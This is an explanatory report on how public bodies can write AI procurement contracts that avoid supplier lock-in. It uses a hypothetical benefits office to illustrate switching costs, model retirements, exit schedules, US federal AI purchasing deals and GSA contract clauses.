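# Contract terms that keep public-sector AI deployments reversible

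## What must be recoverable when a public body buys AI

An AI deployment is reversible if the public body can stop using the system and restore the public service by other means, within a known time and at a known cost. The opposite is lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even when a better or cheaper option exists. The contract affects which outcome the buyer gets, because it can settle in advance what the supplier must hand over, how much notice it must give and who pays for the move.

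Governments now spend heavily on AI. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) puts UK government contracts for AI projects at £573 million by August 2025, more than in all of 2024. US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion between 2022 and 2024.

Both terms come from older kinds of IT. In *Cloud computing*, a text from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reversibility means that the customer retrieves its data and application files and the provider then deletes its copies. A customer could get all of that and still have no working service, so a public body needs the wider meaning. The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013) traced lock-in to missing information. An authority cannot easily change provider because no other provider can learn enough about the system to take it over. Missing information also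 causes lock-in with AI, but there are several other causes.

A hypothetical benefits office receives 2,000 claims a day. A caseworker can handle 20 a day unaided, or 50 with an AI system that reads the documents, checks them against the rules and drafts a decision. With the AI, the office has cut its caseworkers from 100 to 40. If the AI stops working, those 40 can handle only 800 claims a day, and the backlog will grow by 1,200 a day.

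The office deals with a chain of companies. It signs with a main contractor, here an integrator, a firm that builds a system on models or hosting supplied by others. The integrator buys access to a model from its developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the model runs in the data centres of a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a real chain of this kind, in which Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a US software contractor, in late 2024 to bring its Claude models to American intelligence and defence users on AWS.

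The benefits office has a contract only with the integrator. Any terms it wants the developer or the host to follow must be passed on through flow-down, a duty on the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. The US General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies, has proposed a data-protection clause that works this way. It would apply to developers, operators and service providers who never signed the main contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

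Before signing a public contract, the buyer works out what it needs, publishes an invitation to tender with draft terms, compares bids and makes an award. The supplier then builds the service and runs it for an initial term, which the buyer may extend. Near the end, the buyer tenders again or takes the work back in-house. Procurement law limits the buyer's options at that point. Partnerships UK warns in its *ICT Services Agreement*, an older template for British public bodies, that even keeping the old service going month by month may breach the rules. The buyer usually has the most leverage before signature, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*. Yet Partnerships UK observed that exit is unlikely to be a priority for either side while they prepare tenders and bids.

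Public bodies sometimes acquire AI without a separate tender. In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that this happens when agencies renew broader technology contracts that now include AI, or adopt a contract that another state negotiated. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, and 77% of the provisions are boilerplate.

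### The layers of a deployment

After an exit, the office would need to recover six layers: data, configuration, integrations, model, hosting and staff. It can lose any one of them without losing the others.

The data layer holds the claim files, the letters, the AI's drafts, the caseworkers' corrections and the logs of who decided what. The office cannot pay people without the files, and if it loses only the logs, it may be unable to explain a refusal when a claimant appeals. Suppliers contest parts of this layer, and Partnerships UK noted that contractors often resist handing over data about how they run their own operations.

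Configuration is everything that turns a general model into a benefits assistant. It includes the prompts (written instructions to the model), the searchable index of benefit rules that the model consults, the filters on its output, and the test cases with known right answers. Morgan Lewis argues that such items can matter as much to a move as the data. If the office loses them, a new supplier has to rediscover how the office interprets its rules, such as who counts as a member of a household. It is often unclear who owns the configuration. The Law Society of Ireland's *Resist AI 'accidental lock-in' warning to firms* (2026) covers a Dublin panel at which Rob Owens of the Central Bank asked who had configured a company's AI agents, and whether the company would move them to a new platform or rebuild them.

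This layer can also disappear when a supplier drops a product. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI gave notice on 3 June 2026 that it would close three services on 30 November: its storage for customers' prompts, its tool for running tests, and Agent Builder. A customer that kept the only copy of its prompts on the platform had just under six months to move them.

Integrations connect the AI to the office's other systems. One fetches the claim from the case-management system, another checks income against tax records, and a third passes the decision to payments. If they break, caseworkers may have to retype the AI's answers, even if the AI itself still works. LOTI's *How to tell if you are locked-in with vendors*, advice for London councils, treats undocumented or proprietary interfaces as a sign of lock-in because only the vendor's consultants can connect anything new. Vendors can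 also shut down published interfaces. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down its Assistants API, through which customers' software reached its models, in August 2026.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are learned in training and determine how it responds. The developer of a proprietary model normally keeps the weights, so the office is paying only for access. When access ends, the drafting stops, and a clause about returning data will not restore it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them under a licence, so the buyer no longer depends on the developer for access but needs hardware and staff to run the model.

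The choice of host determines where the model runs, and a benefits office may be legally required to keep the health and income records in its claims within the country. A model available from one host can be missing from another. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint had to replace the model behind a customer-service product. Five candidates passed its tests, but only one was available in all four non-US regions it compared. That model could not process files, so Verint chose a second model to use alongside it.

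The last layer is staff who can do the work unaided. A handover clause cannot return this capacity because no supplier holds it. It is also the benefits office's largest gap, because the 60 missing caseworkers account for the whole shortfall of 1,200 claims a day.

### How a deployment ends

The UK government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025), part of its standard contract for large service deals, distinguishes ordinary exits from emergency exits. An exit is ordinary if the contract expires or is terminated with at least six months' notice. It is an emergency exit if the contract is terminated with less notice, if either side terminates it wrongfully, or if the service stops before the notice period ends. The supplier must plan for both, and must write the emergency plan assuming that it may be unable to give full help.

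Planned expiry is the easiest case because everyone has known the date from the start. A buyer who terminates for convenience (without any fault by the supplier) can also choose the timing. Termination for fault tends to come faster and with more ill will. An insolvent supplier may be willing to help but have no staff left to do it. Partnerships UK adds less obvious endings, including a change of control at the contractor that the buyer objects to, and termination by the contractor when the buyer is in material breach.

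Model retirement is different because the contract with the integrator continues. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own service, so the notice would go to the integrator rather than the benefits office. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates for the same models. The office may therefore learn of a retirement late, or plan for the wrong date, unless its contract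 requires the integrator to pass on the notice.

A supplier can also refuse a use that it decides breaks its policies, or withdraw the service altogether. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls this risk "supplier boundary control" and argues that procurement remedies such as rollback rights do not solve it alone, because the system must also be designed to allow for a different model. A government ban can also leave an agency without its supplier's model. In early 2026, the US government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

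The British schedule defines both kinds of exit by the end of the contract or of the services under it. A retirement that leaves the integrator in place and the contract running would not by itself set the exit plan in motion, even though the office might lose more that day than at an ordinary expiry. Each ending needs its own terms:

| Event | Likely warning | Terms that answer it |
|---|---|---|
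| Planned expiry | Years | Exit plan; transition assistance (the outgoing supplier's work to hand over the service); data return |
| Termination for convenience | The buyer chooses | The same, plus a limit on termination charges |
| Termination for the supplier's fault | Weeks or months | Emergency part of the exit plan; regular exports during the contract |
| Supplier insolvency | Signs of financial distress, or none | Exit plan update on distress; escrow (a deposit of software with a third party, for release to the buyer) |
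| Model retirement | Two weeks to six months | Duty to pass on notice; right to test the successor model; buyer's rights in prompts and test cases |
| Supplier refusal | Possibly none | Flow-down of service commitments; right to substitute another model; fallback |
| Legal or political ban | Depends on the order | Right to substitute or leave without penalty; fallback |

Fallback means a way to deliver the service, possibly at reduced volume, while the AI is unavailable. It is the only entry that still helps when every company in the chain has stopped cooperating.

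### Why a right to terminate is not enough

Termination releases the parties from future obligations, but it does not move prompts, rebuild integrations or hire caseworkers. If the benefits office terminated its contract tomorrow, it would stop paying for the AI but would still clear only 800 claims a day. The company it had just dismissed would hold most of what it needs to recover. Partnerships UK warned that the circumstances of an exit affect how willing both sides are to cooperate and what they think of the cost.

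Evidence from before the current wave of AI supports the same conclusion. In a 2011 survey of 244 procuring authorities, cited by the European Commission, at least 40% considered changing systems too costly because they would also have to change many other systems that used the original system's data. A quarter felt unable to change because they feared their information would not transfer. These are officials' opinions, not measured costs. But IT contracts expire, so these buyers would eventually have had a legal way out, and they doubted they could afford to use it.

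Timing is also a problem. After a termination notice, the UK government schedule gives the supplier 20 working days to submit a final exit plan and the parties another 20 to agree it. Together these steps can take up to 56 calendar days, while Anthropic may give as little as 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The last approved plan stays in force in the meantime, but that helps only if the plan is adequate.

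### What AI adds to older exit terms

In the 1990s and 2000s, large public bodies in Britain and elsewhere outsourced whole computer operations, often including staff and equipment, and everything had to be divided up again when the contracts ended. Exit schedules became common as a result. The Partnerships UK template covers hardware, licences, third-party contracts, data, know-how and the employees whose jobs may transfer by law, and already separates ordinary from emergency exit. According to its *Model Services Contract Terms*, the Cabinet Office, the UK department behind the current standard contracts, reserves its full terms for deals that are above £20 million or similarly complex. *The Mid-Tier Contract* (2019), the Cabinet Office's version for smaller deals, also has an exit schedule.

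Such schedules work best when the service still exists on the last day and a competent successor can reproduce it from good records. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Casey and colleagues estimate that models must be replaced roughly every 12 months, so a ten-year contract could go through about ten models, each replaced on the developer's timetable.

A new model also does not reliably behave like the one it replaces. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a business search tool whose prompts passed every test on the model they were written for. The same prompts passed 98% of tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on another successor. Rewriting the prompts brought the GPT-4.1 result back to 100%. At 2,000 claims a day, a 2% failure rate would mean 40 wrong or broken drafts daily. At Verint, by contrast, the old prompt worked surprisingly well on new models. Several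 of them answered more accurately than the model they were to replace, though two others could not keep to the required output format. A successor may be better, but the buyer can find out only by testing, so it must be able to take the test cases away.

Staff skills are the least settled part of what must be recoverable. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an employer that gains output today by leaving more work to the AI but loses some of the skill it will need when the AI fails. The model assumes this loss, so it cannot show how much skill is lost in practice. The best measurements come from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%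 after AI came into routine use. The study compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI use and found no significant loss. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. But in both countries, doctors still carried out every examination by hand while the AI highlighted possible polyps. A caseworker who approves drafts gets less practice than that, and may lose more skill. Both studies measured detection rather than speed, so neither gives a figure for the benefits office. But if its caseworkers' unaided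 output fell by the same proportion as the Polish detection rate, about a fifth, the 800 claims a day would become about 630.

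## Estimating the cost of leaving before signing

The benefits office has only 40 caseworkers left, so it is in a weak position if its supplier asks for more money. Its position was stronger before it signed, when several suppliers wanted the contract and any of them could lose it by asking too much. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many bidders compete at first, but once the buyer and the winner have fitted their work to each other, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. The office's staff have learned the winner's system, and its payments software connects to it. A rival would have to be cheap enough, or good enough, to justify retraining the staff and reconnecting the software.

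Suppliers know when they bid that leaving later will be costly for the buyer. In the two-period model of Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), firms charge less in the first period to win customers, then charge more in the second, when those customers would find it costly to leave. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a review of later research by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, concludes that competition for new customers can sometimes make up for what those customers overpay later. More often, switching costs weaken competition overall, and they also keep buyers from moving when a better supplier appears. A low opening price may therefore be a good deal, but the buyer needs to know how much of the saving the supplier could take back through higher prices later.

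### The most an incumbent can charge

Suppose the office's initial term is about to end, it needs the service for three more years, and the contract leaves the price of an extension open. A rival would do the same work for $1.6 million a year, and moving to the rival would cost $1.5 million once. Leaving pays only if the yearly saving times the remaining years exceeds the switching cost:

(P − R) × T > S

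P is the incumbent's yearly price, R is the rival's yearly price, S is the switching cost and T is the number of years remaining. The office gains by leaving only if P is greater than R + S/T. In this case, the switching cost of $1.5 million, spread over three years, is $0.5 million a year. The rival charges $1.6 million a year, so the incumbent can charge up to $2.1 million a year before the office would gain by leaving.

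Portability terms would oblige the supplier to hand over data, prompts and test cases in a form that a rival can use. If those terms cut S to $0.6 million, the ceiling would fall to $1.8 million a year. The office could then save up to $0.3 million a year, or $0.9 million over the three years, if it stayed with the supplier. If it left, it would save $0.9 million on the move. On these figures, the office should not pay more than $0.9 million extra for the terms.

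An incumbent may charge less than the ceiling, perhaps because it wants a good reference or does not know how much a move would cost its customer. The formula also leaves out several things that can push the ceiling up or down:

- **Discounting.** The office pays for the move now but collects the savings later. If it discounts future savings at 5% a year, the ceiling rises from $2.1 million to about $2.15 million.
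- **Risk.** A move can overrun or fail, and claimants would bear much of the harm. A cautious office might stay even when the incumbent charges somewhat more than the ceiling.
- **Quality.** If a caseworker could handle only 45 claims a day with the rival's system, instead of 50, the office would need 45 caseworkers instead of 40. At an assumed $80,000 each, that adds $0.4 million a year to the rival's real price and to the ceiling. A better rival would lower it.

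The rule also works only if a rival can take over in time. If the price goes up next month and a move takes nine months, the office would have to process claims by hand in the meantime. Replacing its 60 missing caseworkers would cost $4.8 million a year, before recruitment and training. An incumbent that can change its price at short notice could therefore ask for far more than $2.1 million.

### What goes into the switching cost

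The office can estimate S in six parts. The figures below are invented and use daily costs of $1,000 for a technical specialist and $400 for a caseworker.

| Part of S | How to estimate it | Without portability terms | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Run a trial export, count the days needed to make the files load elsewhere, and add transfer fees | $0.10m | $0.02m |
| Rebuilding integrations and configuration | List every connection, prompt, filter and index, and ask a rival to quote for each | $0.50m | $0.18m |
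| Re-testing | Count the test cases needed and the days to prepare, run and check them | $0.15m | $0.05m |
| Security approval | Ask the security team how long the last similar approval took | $0.10m | $0.10m |
| Retraining | Multiply staff by days of training and daily cost | $0.05m | $0.05m |
| Parallel running | Multiply months of overlap by the rival's monthly fee | $0.60m | $0.20m |
| **Total** | | **$1.50m** | **$0.60m** |

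The office should check the fee for exporting its data and the conditions for avoiding that fee. Some cloud hosts waive it for customers who are leaving, and EU law restricts such charges. But a waiver may have a time limit. Google's allows 60 days, which the company told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was long enough, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. An office that planned to copy its files in stages over four months could miss the deadline.

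Rebuilding is expensive mainly when nobody has documented how the old connections work. In the example, the specialists need 500 days without documentation and 180 with it. Before signing, the office can ask each bidder what it would charge to take over from one of the others.

Re-testing can be expensive if the contract doesn't say who keeps the test cases. The office has thousands of past decisions, but most began as AI drafts, so they are a poor check on a new AI. If the supplier keeps the test cases, caseworkers may have to decide 2,000 old claims again without AI help. At 20 claims a day, that takes 100 working days and costs $40,000, on top of the specialists' time.

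Portability terms do little to speed up security approval, because the office must still check the new supplier. It can save time by choosing one that another public body has already approved. The US General Services Administration gives federal agencies this advice in *Buy SI*, its guide to buying AI. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Military systems may also need recertification.

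Three days of training for 40 caseworkers costs $48,000 in staff time. It also takes them away from 6,000 claims, so the office would have to stagger the training or pay overtime. The largest item is parallel running, in which both systems process the same claims until the office trusts the new one. The office pays both suppliers during this period, which lasts four and a half months in the first column. If the office had its own test cases, it could find most faults beforehand and cut the period to six weeks.

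S is close to zero at signing because there is nothing to move yet. The office should estimate S for the end of the initial term, when staff will have formed habits over several years and the supplier will have added unplanned connections. A range is safer than a single figure because rebuilding may take longer than expected. If it took twice as long, S would be $2.0 million and the incumbent's ceiling would be about $2.27 million.

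The estimate should exclude anything the office would pay for even if it stayed. For example, when a developer retires a model, the office must test a replacement whether or not it changes supplier. Most of the $0.15 million for re-testing should then be left out of S, so leaving is relatively cheap when a model is retired.

### Evidence from cloud computing

Regulators have studied switching between providers more closely in cloud hosting, on which most AI services depend, than in AI itself. In its final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (July 2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority drew on data and statements from cloud providers and their customers, and reported that less than 1% of customers change provider each year. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic infrastructure across the UK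 and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5–10%.

A low switching rate does not by itself prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which strong competition would normally prevent. Many customers thought that moving or using several clouds was not worthwhile. The obstacles they faced match several rows of the table above. Providers charge egress fees for moving data out, their features and interfaces differ, and the skills that staff learn on one cloud may not transfer to another. Egress fees most affect smaller customers and those that store a lot of data, such as a benefits office with years of scanned documents.

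The CMA's figure of about £500 million a year illustrates what UK customers would lose if prices were 5% too high; the CMA did not measure how much they actually overpay. It also examined two practices that resemble the opening bargains in Klemperer's model: free credits, and agreements in which customers commit to spend a certain amount. It concluded that neither was harming competition at the time, although larger credits might do so in future because small providers cannot match them.

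These findings apply only loosely to a public body buying AI. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS appeared to be the largest cloud providers to the public sector, as they are elsewhere, but it gave no separate switching rate for public customers. The European Commission's 2011 survey covered public buyers but recorded only their opinions. The CMA also found that AI had only a limited influence on customers' choice of cloud in 2025, and expected that influence to grow.

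British buyers still have little legal protection from these costs. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to prioritise those investigations, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' commentary *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* records that both companies were instead taking steps to lower egress fees and make their services work better with others.

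By October, the CMA had decided that more could be done, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technologies, one for controlling who can access a system and one for running software across many machines. It has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft, but in business software rather than cloud services. The deadline for that decision is February 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft to face UK competition probe over business software practices*. For now, a British office should use its host's current egress fees in its estimate.

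### AI for a dollar

US federal agencies have recently been able to buy AI at very low opening prices through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that it would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Within days, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 and Google offered Gemini for $0.47. In *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*, Bell reports that each price covered a year's access. Later reports, including Robles (2026), *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, describe the Claude price as $1 per user.

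By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people. But a month before the main offers were due to end, agencies knew their opening price but not P, and they could learn little from the public terms about what would follow. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* found that Google's reseller required customers to renew at an unspecified price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and the reseller's page for Claude gave only the date when access would end.

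The prices below come from GSA's list of 25 November 2026. Developers measure and charge for use in tokens, which are small units of text.

| Tool | Opening price | Price in late November 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off token charges | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off token charges | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Unchanged | February 2027 |
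| Grok | $0.42 per agency | Unchanged | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Unchanged | March 2027 |
| USAi, GSA's own platform | Free | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date listed |

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals have no minimum purchase, so an agency can reduce or stop its spending. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports that OpenAI is also waiving a monthly fee of $15 per user. The published terms do not show what any agency has paid since the change. They set a percentage discount, so the bill depends on list prices and on how much staff use the tools. If Anthropic raised its list price by two-thirds, an agency with a 40% discount would pay today's full price. If a successor model used twice as many tokens per claim, the bill would double even at the same price per token.

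Buyers may struggle to predict such bills. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner, which blames vendors for not explaining clearly how they calculate and bill for tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption regularly.

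The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the clearest sign of dependence so far. It gave its whole workforce Claude in December 2025, a couple of months after giving them ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. On 19 October 2026, 12 days before the Claude offer was due to end, HHS announced plans to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising.

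Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, thought the sole-source award looked like an admission of dependence, and pointed out that HHS had described fairly general chatbot services (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). Her criticism is persuasive, given that HHS had already rolled out a rival product. Still, the department planned to hold a competition later, and a short extension avoids a gap in service. The Food and Drug Administration had also shown that part of HHS could switch, when it began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year after the government's ban on Anthropic.

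GSA makes a reasonable case for the cheap offers. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing service, said in GSA's announcement of the new ChatGPT deal that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, although a discount saves money only if the agency would otherwise have bought the product at the higher price. A trial also gives an agency figures on its own usage, which it needs to forecast a bill or write a tender. Because several companies made offers at once, agencies could also compare them and keep more than one.

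Tillipman worries mainly about habit. According to FedScoop, she accepts that the offers may not technically tie agencies to one product, but says staff build projects and routines around a tool and "most people just stay" because moving is so troublesome. She also cites the US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which warn against "buying-in", where a bidder offers a price below cost and expects to recover the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. She predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal. The first renewals only partly support this prediction. Agencies now pay for usage that used to cost them almost nothing, but they still got large discounts and made no commitment to spend.

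Very low prices can also weaken the competitors that a buyer will need later. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform, filed a formal protest against the $1 deals in August 2025, according to Bell. If smaller suppliers cannot match such prices and leave the market, the best remaining rival may charge more, which would let the incumbent charge more too.

To value such an offer with the formula, suppose a supplier gives the benefits office its first year free but does not fix the price for the next three. The office saves the $1.6 million it would have paid the rival. If S is $1.5 million, the supplier can recover that amount by charging $0.5 million a year more than the rival, leaving the office only $0.1 million better off. If S is $0.6 million, the office keeps at least $1.0 million. A free offer is safest when S is small or the contract fixes the later price. The Open Contracting Partnership's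 *Best practices in AI procurement* advises buyers who are offered a free pilot to ask the vendor, "What is your usual fee structure?"

If an agency uses a chatbot only to draft emails and summarise documents, S may be little more than the cost of retraining, and a dollar is probably a bargain. But if the agency spends the discounted year connecting the chatbot to its case files and payments, then when the offer ends it will face the same kinds of switching cost as the benefits office.

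## Making recoverability a condition of the tender

The benefits office should ask for its portability terms, worth up to $0.9 million, in the tender. It can include them as a pass-or-fail specification, which excludes any bid that does not meet it; a scored criterion, which gives more marks to better offers; or a contract condition, which the winner must carry out after signature.

### One requirement in three forms

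Suppose the office wants another supplier to be able to take over the service within a reasonable time. In an annex to the tender, it lists the materials a successor would need: claim files, logs, prompts, the index of benefit rules, test cases and documentation for every integration. It leaves out the model's weights, because a tender that demanded them might attract no bids.

| Form | Sample wording |
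|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail specification | Another competent supplier must be able to take over the service within 120 working days, using the Annex A materials and no software that only the tenderer can supply. The Office will reject any tender that does not show how. |
| Scored criterion | The Office will award up to 5 marks out of 100 for a shorter takeover period: 0 for 120 working days, 3 for 90, and 5 for 60 or fewer. A period earns marks only if the tenderer supports it with evidence, such as a past handover or a detailed plan. |
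| Contract condition | The Supplier shall give the Office an up-to-date copy of the Annex A materials every six months. If an independent reviewer finds that a successor could not take over from them within the period the Supplier tendered, the Supplier shall correct them within 20 working days at its own cost. The Office may withhold 5% of the monthly charge until it does. |

With the pass-or-fail version, no bidder can make up for poor exit terms with a low price. But the office would have to reject an otherwise excellent bid that offered 130 days. It could not safely relax the limit for one bidder after the deadline, because other firms might have bid if they had known the limit was flexible. This version therefore suits requirements that several suppliers can already meet. The office can check this by asking suppliers before it publishes the tender.

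A scored criterion works better when the office does not know how much suppliers can offer. However, a bidder could score nothing on exit and still win on price, so the office should work out what its marks are worth in money. Suppose the lowest bid gets all 60 marks for price, and a bid at price P gets 60 × (lowest price ÷ P). One supplier bids $1.6 million a year with a 120-day takeover, and a second offers the same quality with a 60-day takeover and earns five marks for exit. Those marks offset the second supplier's higher price until its price score falls to 55, at about $1.75 million a year. The office would pay up to about $0.15 million a year more for the faster exit, or $0.44 million over a three-year term. If the faster exit earned ten marks, the office would pay up to $0.96 million more over the term, which exceeds the value of all the portability terms together.

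Only the contract condition gives the office something to enforce once the service is running, but on its own it gives bidders no reason to offer more than the minimum. The office would do best to use all three: a 120-day limit that every bid must meet, marks for a shorter period, and a contract that holds the winner to the period it offered. If the office doesn't write that period into the contract, it may have paid extra for a promise it cannot enforce.

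### Legal limits on what a buyer can ask

Under the EU's 2014 procurement directive, requirements in all three forms must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. The takeover requirement is linked because it concerns how this particular service would change hands. Extra marks for suppliers that make all their products portable for all their customers would probably lack that link. The buyer must also publish its criteria and their weights in advance, and it should normally describe what it needs without naming a product, so asking for "an open, documented format" is safer than naming one company's format.

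Requirements must also be proportionate. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 applies this test to award criteria, taking into account the nature, complexity and cost of the contract. A review every six months is easy to justify for a $1.6 million-a-year system that helps decide whether people get benefits, but harder to justify for a $10,000 chatbot, because the review could cost more than the product.

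The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 further limits the exit terms that US federal agencies can demand. It requires them to prefer commercial products and, as far as practicable, restricts the clauses in such purchases to those that implement other laws or match standard commercial practice. A supplier can therefore object that an exit term is not customary in its market. An agency can answer this better if its market research shows that suppliers already accept similar terms from private customers.

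### What federal agencies must ask for

The main US policy on lock-in in AI purchases is memorandum M-25-22, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, distinguishes what agencies must do from what they should do:

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Test the solutions on offer, as far as practicable | State an interest in bids that reduce lock-in, for example through knowledge transfer, portability, clear licences and transparent prices |
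| Lock-in terms in the contract | Include terms on the subject, where applicable | No fixed list; the examples include rights to code and models produced under the contract |
| Licensing | Set out what each side owns | Match the scope of licences to the intended use, to avoid lock-in |
| Continued access | No separate duty | Make sure the parts needed to run and monitor the system stay available for as long as necessary |
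| Handover | No separate duty | Plan transfers with the supplier as soon as the agency decides not to extend |

An agency must therefore address lock-in in its contract but has wide discretion over how. It could arguably comply with a sentence on transparent pricing and nothing on handover. The most practical help is a footnote listing supplier practices an agency could score, including well-defined interfaces, documentation and test scripts that help move a tool to another vendor, and prices without minimum spending or exclusive discounts.

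The memo covers contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after Vought signed it, and older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. It does not cover intelligence agencies or AI bought as a component of a national security system, so many military users of Claude through Palantir would fall outside it. It also does not cover common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. State and city governments may copy the memo but do not have to follow it.

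### The GSA clause

GSA's data-protection clause for AI (552.239-7001) took effect on 19 October 2026 and is much narrower than the version GSA first proposed. GSA circulated a first draft in January, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and a second in March.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It overrode conflicting terms from the contractor or its "service providers", such as a developer or cloud host, and made the contractor responsible for those providers' compliance. The draft also banned foreign AI systems and gave the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful purpose. It barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of their suppliers' policies.

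The draft had paragraphs on exporting data and testing successor models, but it let the parties to an individual order revise those paragraphs by agreement. An agency that badly wanted a particular product could have bargained away its exit rights in individual orders.

After contractors asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and left the clause out of the next update of its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies can order from (GovWin, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

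GSA published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the draft applied only where a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would process government data. It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for models from US companies. It also entitled contractors to written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

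GSA had also narrowed its licence to the purposes in each contract and dropped the March rule against refusals by AI models, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Contractors had attacked that rule because commercial AI has built-in safety limits. Without it, an agency that fears a refusal needs a right to substitute another model.

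*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the more than 75 comments on the June draft, many of which asked which company in the chain should carry the duties. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would hold platform providers responsible for models they do not control and that its terms were incompatible with customary commercial practice, the test from the 1994 act. Nvidia, the chip company, was concerned instead about duties passed down to companies that publish open-weight models. Such a company may never see government data or deal with the government, so it could not carry out those duties, and contractors would have to stop using its model. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, also called these duties unworkable and asked for a phased start (PSC, 2026).

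Nvidia's point matters for lock-in because a clause that excluded open-weight models would remove one of the buyer's best ways to avoid depending on a single developer. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had made a similar argument in a July letter. Those four have commercial interests in the outcome, but the argument is sound.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Officials could use it immediately in new contracts and choose to add it to existing ones. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now pass the clause's duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the June draft had assigned duties by role. Contractors must make "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors.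 They do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. The exception does not cover models with only public weights, so Nvidia got only part of what it sought.

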